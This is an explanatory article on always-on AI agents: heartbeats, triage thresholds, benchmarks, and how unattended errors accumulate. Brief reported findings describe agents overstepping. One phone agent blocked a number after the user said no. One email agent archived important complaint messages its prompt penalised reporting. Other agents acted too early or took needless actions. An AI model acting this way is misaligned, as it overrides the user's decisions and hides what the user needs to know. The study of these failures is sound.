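# Always-on AI agents that act between user sessions: how they work, how they fail and how they can be overseen

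## What is an always-on agent, and what does it do between sessions?

An always-on agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that keeps information from one period of work to the next and can start work without a message from its user. It might monitor a mailbox, a calendar, a code repository or the price of a television. A timer or a change in something it monitors prompts it to start work. Some agents only report what they find, while others answer emails, move appointments and edit files while their user is asleep or busy. Always-on agents spread in 2026, first with the open-source program OpenClaw and from the autumn with commercial products such as OpenAI's dots.

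A language model on its own only turns text into text. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding tools and a loop. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. The resulting transcript of messages and tool calls is a session.

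In a chat product, the user starts this loop by typing and is often still there when it ends. If a clock or an incoming email starts it, the agent can begin work at any hour, and nobody may be watching when it acts. The loop is the same either way, but according to *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the software around it differs. That software controls when the agent starts working, what carries over from one stretch of work to the next and how the results reach the user.

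### The wake and sleep cycle

The name "always-on agent" is slightly misleading, because the agent does nothing between sessions. No model is running, and the operator pays for no model computation. Ordinary software stays on, such as a database, a clock and a small program that checks for new entries. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes".

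A hypothetical assistant looks after one person's email, calendar and files. It receives 200 events a day. An event is anything from outside that can wake the agent, such as an email, an alert or a change in a file. Most events need no response. The assistant takes 20 routine actions a day, such as filing a receipt or confirming a meeting, and gets 1% of them wrong. These figures are invented.

A dentist's office emails a user to ask whether Thursday's appointment can move from two o'clock to three. Software adds the email to a list of waiting events. A session starts, and the model receives the agent's standing instructions, some stored notes and the text of the email. It requests the calendar, finds three o'clock free, moves the appointment and sends a reply. The agent then saves a note of what it did and stops until the next event.

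Anthropic calls each such stretch of work a run. A run with no user present is an unattended run. The dentist's email led to an unattended run, during which the user may have been on a train.

The saved note matters because a new session starts blank. *Long-running Agents*, by Osmani, repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. If the dentist's office replies the next day with only "that works", an assistant without notes may not know what "that" refers to. Keeping one session open forever would not solve the problem, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and Osmani adds that performance degrades well before that limit. So the agent needs persistent memory, meaning stored text or data that it carries from one session into later ones.

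Whether something survives an agent's sleep depends on where the developer put it. On Cloudflare's platform, stored state, database records and schedules survive a shutdown, but variables in working memory, timers inside the running program and unfinished network requests do not. If a developer keeps the next wake-up time only in working memory, the agent may never wake again.

### The five parts around the model

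Anthropic breaks the surrounding software into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Timers start a run without an outside event. Memory carries information from one session to the next. Permissions limit what the agent can do. Software outside the model enforces them, so they do not depend on the model's judgment. The outbox delivers the agent's work to the user.

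Anthropic gives two reasons for using an event inbox instead of having each source of events (the mail server, the calendar, the code repository) call the agent directly. With direct calls, two events that arrive at the same moment can start two competing runs, and a crash can lose an event.

Suppose the dentist's email arrives in the same second as a client's request to meet on Thursday at three. With direct calls, two runs start at once. Both read the calendar, find three o'clock free, and accept. Nobody could find an error by reading either transcript alone. A crash is even harder to notice. If the program stops just after the email arrives, the email may still be in the mailbox, but there is no record that the agent should have dealt with it.

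The remedy is to separate receiving an event from working on it. In the simplest version of Anthropic's design, a small program called a handler writes each incoming event to a durable list, usually a database table. A second program, the worker, reads from the list and starts the agent. The list records the status of every event, so a worker that restarts after a crash can find the unfinished ones. The worker can also discard duplicates, which are common because many services resend a notice when they get no reply. If a single worker handles the events one at a time, it reaches the client's request after the dentist's appointment is already in the calendar.

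An inbox of this kind is better at preventing lost events than repeated actions. If the worker crashes after the agent has replied to the dentist but before the list shows the event as done, a restart could send the reply twice. A duplicate confirmation is harmless, but a duplicate payment isn't, so the developer also needs a record of which actions the agent has already taken.

### Heartbeats, scheduled jobs and event triggers

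Three kinds of signal can start a run. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to check whether anything needs attention. A scheduled job, which programmers often call a cron job after a Unix tool, runs a particular task at a set time. An event trigger starts the agent when something happens.

OpenClaw made the heartbeat familiar. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat*, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for users who connect through certain Anthropic logins. Each time, the software sends the model the same short message, with instructions to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it. The file is a plain-text checklist that the user can edit or ask the agent to edit. A sample checklist has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, when a task is stuck, write down what is missing and ask about it next time.

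Most heartbeats find nothing that needs attention, and users would soon switch off an agent that messaged them every half hour to say so. The standing message therefore includes an instruction to reply HEARTBEAT_OK in those cases. If the reply starts or ends with that phrase and the rest is no more than 300 characters, OpenClaw discards the whole reply. If a model writes the phrase and then adds a short warning about a deadline that afternoon, the user never sees the warning. OpenClaw's instructions are to leave the phrase out of real alerts, so delivery depends on the model following a formatting instruction.

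Other defaults also keep the heartbeat quiet. The heartbeat runs but sends nothing, not even alerts, to any outside channel until the user names a destination, such as the last chat channel they used. OpenClaw's own chat history hides the heartbeat messages and the empty acknowledgements, although the underlying transcript can keep them for a later audit. If the checklist file exists but is empty, the software skips the run without calling the model. If the file is deleted, however, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

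A heartbeat normally runs in the agent's main session, so the model sees the earlier conversation and can connect a new email to something the user mentioned yesterday. However, this means the software sends the whole history again with every heartbeat. Users can choose a fresh session for each heartbeat, which OpenClaw describes as dramatically cheaper, and they can limit heartbeats to certain hours of the day. They can also give each item on the checklist its own interval, such as every 30 minutes for email and every two hours for the calendar. OpenClaw then includes only the items that are due, and skips the heartbeat when none are.

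*HEARTBEAT.md Example*, a community guide by digitalknk, recommends scheduled jobs (cron) when the timing must be exact, and the heartbeat for checks that can run at roughly regular intervals and benefit from the agent's context. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), a developer's account from December, describes a setup that relies on a schedule alone. A small computer wakes five times a day, starts a session of Anthropic's coding agent and works through eight of Holloran's code repositories. It sorts reported problems, repairs failing tests and builds features he requested the night before. It then submits the changes for his review, and he decides what to merge.

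An event trigger can start the agent before its next scheduled run. By default, OpenClaw queues an event for the next heartbeat, but it can also wake the agent at once. Commercial tools often offer several triggers. For example, HatchWorks, a consultancy, lists three ways to start Anthropic's Claude Code Routines: a schedule, a call from another web service, and a change on the code-hosting site GitHub.

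For the assistant with 200 events a day, the choice of trigger affects both delay and cost. A heartbeat every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day, each with about four new events to handle. If events arrive evenly around the clock, each waits 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. Triggering on every event removes most of that delay but may start 200 runs a day, most of them for newsletters and receipts. A single job at seven each morning is cheapest, but by then the dentist's question could be almost a day old. A developer can also combine these triggers, for instance by running the agent immediately for messages from a few important senders and leaving the rest for the heartbeat.

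When an event wakes the agent, it has to choose whether to ignore the event, tell the user, ask the user or act. This choice is called triage.

### What counts as always-on

Writers disagree about what counts as an always-on agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines it as an agent whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. The survey contrasts this with the usual "episodic" agent, which receives a task, does it and resets. The definition doesn't depend on running time, so a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks qualifies even if it acts only when someone types. A program that runs day and night but forgets everything after each task does not.

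Their notion of state is also broader than what people usually call memory. It includes lists of open commitments, permissions the user has granted, login credentials, records of past actions and the conditions that should wake the agent. For example, a credential that still works after the user meant it to expire is persistent state, though few people would call it a memory.

Anthropic defines an always-on agent as both stateful and proactive, meaning that it manages context across sessions and takes actions without direct supervision. A coding assistant that waits for instructions would not qualify. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) defined an older term, "ambient agents", by two requirements. Human messages should not be their only trigger, and a user should be able to run several at once. He describes memory as useful but does not include it in the definition.

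Here, an "always-on agent" is an AI agent that keeps state between sessions and can start work without a user's message. This definition is close to Anthropic's, and it is useful in practice because it picks out agents that can act on an old mistake while the user is away. An agent that can start work but keeps no state may also act while its user is away, but it begins afresh each time, so a bad note from Monday cannot affect what it does on Friday. If an agent keeps state but cannot start work by itself, it may rely on a bad note only once a user has set it to work. Ding and colleagues point out that much of the reasoning about whether an ordinary agent is safe covers one episode at a time, and treats the agent as behaving well if the prompt is clean and it has authority for its tool calls. That reasoning fails once an earlier episode can shape, or even authorise, the next action.

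The definition doesn't specify where the state is stored. Holloran's agents qualify even if each session starts with no context from earlier ones, because the repositories hold the results of earlier work and each new run picks up whatever has changed.

### From ambient agents to dots

Scheduled programs are as old as multi-user computers, and programmers soon began attaching language models to them. Chase named the pattern in January 2025, when his company LangChain, which makes software for building agents, released an email assistant as a first example. He objected that chat requires the user to start every piece of work and allows them only one conversation at a time. He still wanted the user involved, so his assistant could notify them, ask a question or submit a draft for review. Later that year, Fidji Simo of OpenAI set out a similar aim for consumer products in *A new paradigm of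 proactive, steerable AI*. She wrote that most agents still needed someone to tell them what to do, and that the breakthrough would come when assistants understood their users' goals well enough to help unprompted.

OpenClaw brought the idea to hobbyists and developers at the start of 2026. By 7 January, when the project was still called Clawdbot, its heartbeat already had its main features, including the 30-minute interval and checklist file described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The standing message at that time told the model to consider outstanding tasks and to check up on its user now and then during the day. By July, the default message told the model to follow the checklist strictly and not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, which left the agent less room to find work for itself.

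Companies released more such tools through the spring and summer, mostly for workplaces and developers. In April OpenAI introduced workspace agents for organisations. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents* (2026) describes them as cloud-based assistants that keep working while their users are offline. In June Anthropic added scheduled runs to Claude Managed Agents, its hosting service for developers, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).

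The consumer products arrived within about six weeks of one another. Meta launched Muse on 8 September (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*), and OpenAI presented dots on 29 September. At launch, each dot worked on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and users could link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Anthropic followed with Claude Duet on 21 October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the app sends a brief each morning, monitors the user's connected apps through the day and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026), a list from late October, also includes Google's Gemini Spark, Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot.

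Anthropic attributes the arrival of so many always-on agents at once to falling prices and to better models, which judge more reliably what a user wants and when to check in. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5; on typical workloads the saving was 40%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models. The 40% figure is probably the better guide to the cost of watching an inbox, because a heartbeat that finds nothing is about as short as a task can be. OpenAI's pricing fits the same explanation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots went first to the more expensive Pro plan partly because they need so much computing power. The company attributes the wider release in December to gains in efficiency.

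That release, on 2 December 2026, made dots the most widely available of the three new consumer products. They now come with the Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide and are on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Plus, the cheapest of these plans, costs $20 a month. Dots typically handle small tasks, such as watching for a rise in the user's internet bill, checking apartment listings against a budget, or noticing that a recent purchase has gone on sale and asking before requesting a refund of the difference. In *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Keverenge (2026) describes a new page in the app that shows what the dot is monitoring in the background. Muse does some of the same work for free in the countries where Meta offers it. Faisal reports that neither Muse nor Duet had reached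 European consumers by 3 December. Duet opened only to paying subscribers in the United States, through a waitlist that was still in place at the end of October, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*.

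## How does the agent decide which events matter?

Each of the four triage outcomes suits a different kind of event. The hypothetical assistant can ignore a newsletter. If a contract arrives that only the user can sign, the most it can do is notify them. It should ask the user about a conference invitation, unless it already knows whether they want to go. The dentist's request to move an appointment is simple enough for the assistant to act on if the new time is free.

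The contract and the conference invitation resemble Chase's examples of notify and question, two of his three patterns. In the third, review, the agent prepares an action, such as an outgoing email, and waits for the user to approve it, edit it or comment on it. Because it waits for an answer, a review is closer to a question than to an action.

An agent can ask the user a question and still do the rest of the work itself. Chase (2024), in *UX for Agents, Part 2*, wrote that his assistant asks for his opinion and then writes the reply. Reviews can also be temporary. In a talk in *LIVE*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said that if an agent refunds customers, for example, a person should approve some of the refunds, at least at first.

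Ignoring an event leaves the least trace of the four options. According to LangChain's *How to hire and communicate with an AI Email Assistant*, the assistant marks emails it decides to ignore as read. If it wrongly ignores an email, the user is less likely to find it because it no longer stands out in the inbox. A needless notification takes the user only a glance, and they can see the mistake at once.

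### Cheap checks first, the full agent last

Most events need no action, so developers usually run checks that need less computation before starting the full agent. In an email assistant, software could remove newsletters using a list of known senders, and a small classifier could score the remaining emails. The software could then look up earlier messages from the same person before starting the full agent, which would use its tools and choose an outcome. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for phone notifications. A parser drops low-value notifications and turns the rest into structured records. The software retrieves related events, links each record to an ongoing matter or opens a new one, and then picks a suitable tool or agent for the task.

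Processing time can differ greatly between stages. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated security monitoring at a large cloud company, with about 415,000 events a day. A simple rule took about a microsecond per event, while a language model took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. At one second per event, a single model would need almost five days to process one day's events.

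The drawback is that a later stage cannot recover an event that an earlier stage has dropped. Suppose, hypothetically, that the sender list keeps 95% of the important emails, the classifier keeps 90% of those, and the full agent correctly handles 95% of the ones that reach it. Together, they handle only about 81% of the important emails correctly.

Rules miss events that their author didn't foresee. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) audited an email agent that he runs on his own inbox. The agent stored a type for every email, such as "request" or "update", based partly on keywords and partly on an earlier model's guesses. The stored type was right for 28% of 231 emails, while giving every email the most common type would have been right for 57%. Rules did much better at the narrower job of recognizing automated emails. When a filter for automated senders ran first, none of the systems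 he compared misclassified an automated email.

A simple check can work better than having the agent look at intervals, although it can also miss events because it examines only part of the available information. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks on imitation websites, such as waiting for a share price to reach a target. One version of the agent slept for a while and looked again. The other used a small program that compared the page's text once a second and sent only the changes to a model, which judged whether the awaited event had happened. With GPT-5.4, the version with the simple check completed 75% of the tasks, against 68% for the sleeping version. When the researchers extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, it completed 69% at a median cost of $0.48 per task, against 56% and $4.65 for the sleeping version. It also raised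 fewer false alarms, correctly waiting 95% of the time on 20 tasks where the awaited event never came, against 70% for the sleeping version.

The result was reversed on tasks where the agent had to search, for example by opening each chat to find an attachment. It scored 50% with the page-text check and 60% without it, a difference of only about four tasks. A likely reason is that a new attachment inside an unopened chat may not change the page text being compared.

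Looking up context takes little compute and can add information that the event lacks. When Lucca asked a language model to infer a sender's relationship to him from one email, the model was right 60% of the time. Copying the relationship from the sender's other emails was right 98.6% of the time, but this works only when the sender has other emails, and 37% of the emails came from addresses that appeared only once.

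The model at the end of the pipeline also loses events. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. He got better results by adding a fixed rule that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to a person and left only the less clear cases to the model. In three simulated worlds, the full pipeline found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new worlds, it dismissed four. The pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. An email assistant could use a similar rule to always show the user messages from their child's school, regardless of the model's assessment.

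### When is it worth asking?

Whether the agent should ask depends on how sure it is and how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an action is needed. Let *M* be the loss from missing a needed action, *W* the loss from acting wrongly, and *A* the loss from asking a person, who we assume answers correctly. These values determine the expected loss of each choice.

| Choice | Cost if action is needed | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
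|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | M | 0 | *p*M |
| Ask | A | A | A |
| Act | 0 | W | (1 − *p*)W |

Ignoring is better than asking when *p* is below A/M, because *p*M is then less than A. Acting is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − A/W, because (1 − *p*)W is then less than A. The agent should ask when *p* is between those two values.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question (A), 20 for missing an action and 100 for taking a wrong one. The lower threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and the upper one is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99, so the agent should ask about almost everything that isn't obvious. If the user is asleep, asking means waking them or waiting hours for an answer. Suppose this raises A to 5. The thresholds become 0.25 and 0.95, and the agent should ask only between them.

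When the user is away, the agent therefore ignores more events and also acts more often without approval. If an event has a 15% chance of needing action, the agent would ask about it while the user is at their desk and ignore it at night. If an action has a 97% chance of being right, the agent would wait for approval by day and go ahead at night. In both cases, it has no more information at night than during the day. If the penalty for asking is high enough, the agent never asks. With the other penalties used here, that happens at about 16.7, and the agent then acts when *p* is above 0.83 and ignores the event otherwise.

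This calculation does not justify acting more freely at night, because it holds W fixed and a wrong action may do more harm when nobody is there to notice it. If the user's absence also raises W from 100 to 500, the upper threshold goes back to 0.99. The calculation also assumes that people answer correctly, but someone who gets dozens of questions a day may stop reading them carefully.

Costs also vary by action. If misfiling a receipt costs only 2, the agent should file it whenever *p* is above 0.5. If a wrong payment costs 10,000, the agent should ask unless *p* is above 0.9999, a figure no one could verify for an email assistant. In practice, a person therefore reviews every payment, which is the kind of fixed review Chase recommends for dangerous actions. When the agent has no power to act, it can decide whether to notify the user by comparing the cost of a notification with *p*M. A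 notification usually has a lower cost than a question because it needs no answer.

Whoever writes the agent's instructions can distort its decisions about which events to report. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes an email agent that had to forward anything from external customers to a product manager. The prompt also included a performance measure that counted messages about billing complaints against the agent, which in effect penalized it for telling the user about them. The agent archived all four of the important messages on that topic.

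### What if the probabilities are wrong?

The thresholds work only if *p* is well calibrated. For example, action should be needed in 99% of the events to which the model gives a probability of 0.99. Suppose the true share is 90%. The agent still acts, because 0.99 meets its threshold, but the expected loss from each such action is 10 (a tenth of 100), compared with 1 for asking a question. Even at night, when the loss from asking is 5, acting has twice the expected loss.

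This kind of error is hard to notice because mistakes are rare near the upper threshold. A model that is right 95% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of handling 20 events without a mistake, so a user who watches it for a day could easily conclude that it is ready for more freedom.

Lucca found both overconfidence and underconfidence. One model that ran locally on a graphics card had an average confidence of 0.70 on the emails whose type it got wrong. A simple classifier that he had trained on his own labels identified the type correctly for 79% of emails, but its average confidence was only 0.32, so an agent that required a confidence of 0.99 would hardly ever have acted on its output. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities against labelled examples removed most of the calibration error.

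A developer can also choose the cut-off by trying several on labelled examples and keeping the one whose false alarms and misses do the least total harm. This works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as events more likely to need action are ranked higher. *PRISM* (2026) instead uses calibrated probabilities. Its assistant estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. It then compares the likelihood of acceptance with a threshold based on the likelihood of need and on how harmful false alarms and misses would be. The assistant reasons further only about cases close to the threshold.

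### Why a good filter still raises false alarms

Suppose that 10 of the assistant's 200 daily events need the user's attention, and that a filter flags 90% of those 10 and 5% of the other 190. On an average day, the filter produces 9 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones, and misses one event that mattered. Just over half of the alerts are false, even though the filter classifies almost 95% of events correctly.

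Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare triage systems. If 5% of events are important, a filter that ignored everything would be 95% accurate and could score slightly higher than a useful one. Comparing systems therefore requires knowing the share of important events each one misses and the share of its alerts that are false.

In this example, a flagged event has about a 49% chance of mattering, so under the thresholds above the agent should ask about it, by day or by night. An unflagged event has about a 0.6% chance, so the agent can ignore it. The threshold for acting without asking is 0.99, and for flagged events to reach it, the filter would have to cut its false alerts from 9.5 a day to about one every eleven days.

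The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common important events are. If only 2 of the 200 events mattered, the same filter would produce 1.8 correct alerts and 9.9 false ones. The benchmark in *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) contains 4,539 events from fitness records, home sensors and code repositories, and marks 729 of them (16%) as opportunities to help. The rate is 25% for the fitness records and about 12% for the other two. If 16% of events mattered, about three-quarters of the filter's alerts would be correct. A developer who tunes a filter on one stream of events can't assume that its alerts will be as reliable on another.

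### Does regular waking help?

An event can matter because of something the user said days earlier. If they asked the assistant to book a dentist as soon as a slot opened, the assistant has to remember the request, check for slots and act at the right moment. Psychologists call this prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) tests it by putting eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model reads a short scene, picks one of three ways to continue its current activity, and may also choose actions from a menu. The menu includes tasks that are due, tasks that are not yet due, and decoys.

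The week has 81 scored tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Later messages cancel or change some of them. Eleven sources of information, including the clock, the email and the calendar, stay hidden unless the model retrieves them. The F1 score falls when the model misses a due task or takes an action that isn't due, so a model cannot do well by choosing every action on the menu.

Liu and Gabriel compared several set-ups, three of which had a heartbeat. In one, the model could choose to turn on a reminder every 30 or 60 minutes of simulated time. In the other two, the software set the reminder to one of those intervals, and the model could not turn it off. The reminder could list sources worth checking, but not their contents.

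| Set-up | Average F1 | Mistaken actions, eight models together | Checks of hidden sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| Heartbeat chosen by the model | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Forced, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Forced, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |

Forced heartbeats lowered the average score. The models looked more often, and with a 30-minute heartbeat they completed 60% of the tasks that required checking the clock, up from 46% without a heartbeat. But they also took more than twice as many mistaken actions. Tasks that depended on other hidden sources stayed hard in every set-up, and the best single-agent version on those tasks, the 30-minute heartbeat, scored 15.8%.

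The evidence for the optional heartbeat's advantage is weaker than the table suggests. Most of the gain comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models gained 1.5 points on average, and three of them did worse. The best score with an optional heartbeat was 79.1%, from GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from one run through the same week, and Liu and Gabriel did not test how people would score on it.

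The heartbeat in this test also differs from OpenClaw's, which wakes the agent. Here the model was already running at each of the 80 steps, and the heartbeat only reminded it to look around. A sleeping agent with no timer or trigger would miss everything. The result applies to what happens after waking, when a prompt to check for work can lead a model to find work that isn't there. With a plain to-do list that it updated at every step, the model scored 62.8% and took 134 mistaken actions, the fewest of any set-up.

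### How well do models sort email and alerts?

Lucca's study is one of the few to use a real inbox. Of his 231 emails, in Italian and English, 68 needed a reply or a task. The best language model in his comparison, Gemma 4 26B, would have ignored 3 of these (4%). Nimble v4-max, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text, would have ignored 8 (12%). The simple classifier would have ignored 12 (18%), although it had the highest accuracy on every individual question. Choosing its cut-off according to how serious each kind of error is, as described above, reduced that to 7.

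The language models missed fewer important emails partly because they created more tasks, many of them useless. Gemma 4 26B created 24 tasks, of which 19 were useless, while the classifier created 7, of which 2 were useless. By Lucca's estimate, the classifier is the best choice if a missed email is less than about 7.5 times as bad as a useless task, and Gemma is the best choice above that. With only 68 important emails, however, none of the differences between the leading systems was statistically significant when errors were weighted this way.

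Lucca also asked two people to label 60 of the emails without seeing anyone else's answers. They largely agreed with him on each email's type, but their agreement with him on whether it needed a reply was barely better than chance. He had marked 18 as needing one, while each of them marked 5. Whether an email "needs a reply" seems to depend more on the recipient's habits than on the text. An agent cannot learn those habits from general training, and a stranger does not know them well enough to grade the agent. Lucca's own labels are also an imperfect standard, because he reviewed labels that models had proposed instead of starting from scratch.

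Security teams have a harder version of the problem, since most of their alerts are harmless and a dismissed attack may get no second look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent's work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each agent started from one alert, searched the surrounding logs and decided whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to a person. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best approach missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

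The transcripts suggest that this happened because the agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that all was well. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty search is good evidence of safety only if an attack would have shown up in the search. Asking the agent to review its own decision did not help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

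Tsegai and colleagues built a system that requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than these agents did. One copy of the model investigates and reaches a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the investigation has been thorough enough. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to a person. Since attacks made up 18% of the sample, few of those referrals were false alarms. These results probably overstate how well the system would work on other alerts, because the researchers designed it around failures on the same alerts they then tested it on, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning.

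Newer models can do much better without such a structure, at least on small tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 98% of one set of security alerts and 97.1% of another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% and 88.6%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 75% and 51.4%. But GPT-5 missed one of the five real attacks in the second set. It could still score 97.1% because most of the alerts were not attacks. For the same reason, a filter that ignores every event can be 95% accurate if only 5% of events matter.

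Adobe has used an agent in production to investigate alerts from its e-commerce systems. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that the agent cut the average time to a useful explanation by 90%, with diagnoses as accurate as those of human experts. However, finding the cause of a problem is a different skill from deciding which problems to leave alone.

### Assistants that step in too early

Besides missing events, an assistant can interrupt or act when the user would have preferred to be left alone. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses by ten models in 400 everyday scenarios. In each scenario, the agent sees a series of events, such as emails and calendar entries, and can look up further facts. It may then observe without intervening, draw the user's attention to something, prepare a step or carry it out. For instance, an upcoming trip and a missing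 item might justify a reminder but not a purchase.

The judges accepted 72.9% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went further than the situation justified. Responses came too early almost three times as often as they came too late.

The two best models chose only to observe in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did so in 5% or fewer. Holding back more often also meant that the two best models wrongly stayed silent in about 7% of cases, compared with at most 1.5% for those seven. One person who was not the user in the scenario judged each response, so the percentages depend partly on the judges' own tolerance for interruptions.

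Phone agents tested in *KnowU-Bench* (2026) sometimes failed to act when they should have and sometimes acted when they shouldn't have. One agent did not start a morning weather routine although the conditions for it were met. Another opened a shopping app and began browsing when nothing had called for it. A third received a text from someone who said he was Bob and that this was his new number. The agent asked the user whether it should do something about the message, and the user said no, but it labelled the sender as spam and blocked the number anyway.

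## Why do ordinary errors do more harm when nobody is watching?

An agent can do harm even without an attack. The hypothetical assistant gets 1% of its routine actions wrong. A user who watches it work may spot the first mistake and correct it within a minute. If the user is away, the mistake goes uncorrected, and the agent may repeat it or build on it. The detection delay, which is the time between a wrong action and a person learning of it, can last days or weeks for an unattended agent.

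### Slips and systematic errors

An independent error, or slip, happens by chance and doesn't make the next action more likely to fail. For example, the assistant might once read "next Friday" as this Friday. If it takes 20 actions a day, or 600 in a 30-day month, and has a 1% error rate, it will make 6 errors a month on average. The chance of a month with no errors is only about 0.2% (0.99^600), but about 82% of days have none.

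A systematic error has a single cause that makes every action of one kind wrong. Suppose the user's standing instructions are to forward suppliers' invoices to an accountant who has since left the firm, and 5 of the assistant's 20 daily actions are forwarding these invoices. If the user finds out after 14 days, 70 invoices will have gone to a mailbox that nobody reads. The assistant followed its instructions every time, so a test of the model would have found no fault.

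A check that works well on slips can be useless against a systematic error. If a second agent reviews every action and also errs 1% of the time, independently of the first, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 actions. But a reviewer with the same instructions as the first agent would approve all 70 invoices. Spot checks are better at finding systematic errors than slips. A user who looks at one random action a day has a 25% chance each day of seeing a misdirected invoice and will find the problem after about four days on average, but would see a slip only about once in 100 days.

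Real failures are often partly systematic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each test task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 was right about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of those tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times. Trying again would therefore have fixed few of the failures.

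Agents also create systematic errors when they save a wrong note. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Their sessions restarted every hour, and only the files they had written carried over. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not place a certain rock, and it discovered the mistake only when it happened to try again from higher up. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written. In tests after the 30 hours, removing a false belief from an agent's memory improved its performance, while removing its notes on a useful technique made it worse at the task that needed the technique. Wiping the whole memory to remove one bad note can therefore make an agent worse at other tasks.

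A repeated omission can be harder to spot than a repeated action. *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026) is a developer's account of an agent that runs in a one-minute loop. In this account, the agent planned its next tasks but failed to put them in the calendar. It did this three times in one week before the person working with it emailed to complain.

### How harm grows with the delay

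Let *N* be the number of actions the agent takes in a day, *e* the share that go wrong, and *D* the detection delay in days. At any moment, about *N* × *e* × *D* wrong actions are undetected. For the assistant's slips, with a 14-day delay, that is 20 × 0.01 × 14 = 2.8. For the invoices, *e* is 0.25, so the result is 70.

The harm also depends on how hard each action is to undo. Suppose a wrong action does harm *c* if it is corrected at once, plus *g* for every day it stands. A slip that the user finds after *D* days does *c* + *gD* of harm. With a systematic error, finding one wrong action usually reveals the rest. The oldest has stood for *D* days and the newest for almost none, so they have stood for *D*/2 days on average, and the total harm is about *NeD*(*c* + *gD*/2). *D* appears twice because a longer delay increases both the number of wrong actions and the time each of them stands.

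The table uses invented costs of 1 for *c* and 0.5 for *g*.

| Detection delay | Misdirected invoices | Harm from the invoices | Harm from a month's six slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 days | 35 | 96 | 27 |
| 14 days | 70 | 315 | 48 |

When the delay doubles from 7 to 14 days, the harm from the bad instruction more than triples, while the harm from the slips doesn't quite double. If the user had approved each invoice before the agent sent it, the bad instruction might have done no harm.

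A better model lowers *e*, but it may also raise *D*, because people check less often on something that rarely fails. If the error rate halves and the user waits twice as long between checks, the number of undiscovered errors stays the same, and each goes unnoticed for longer.

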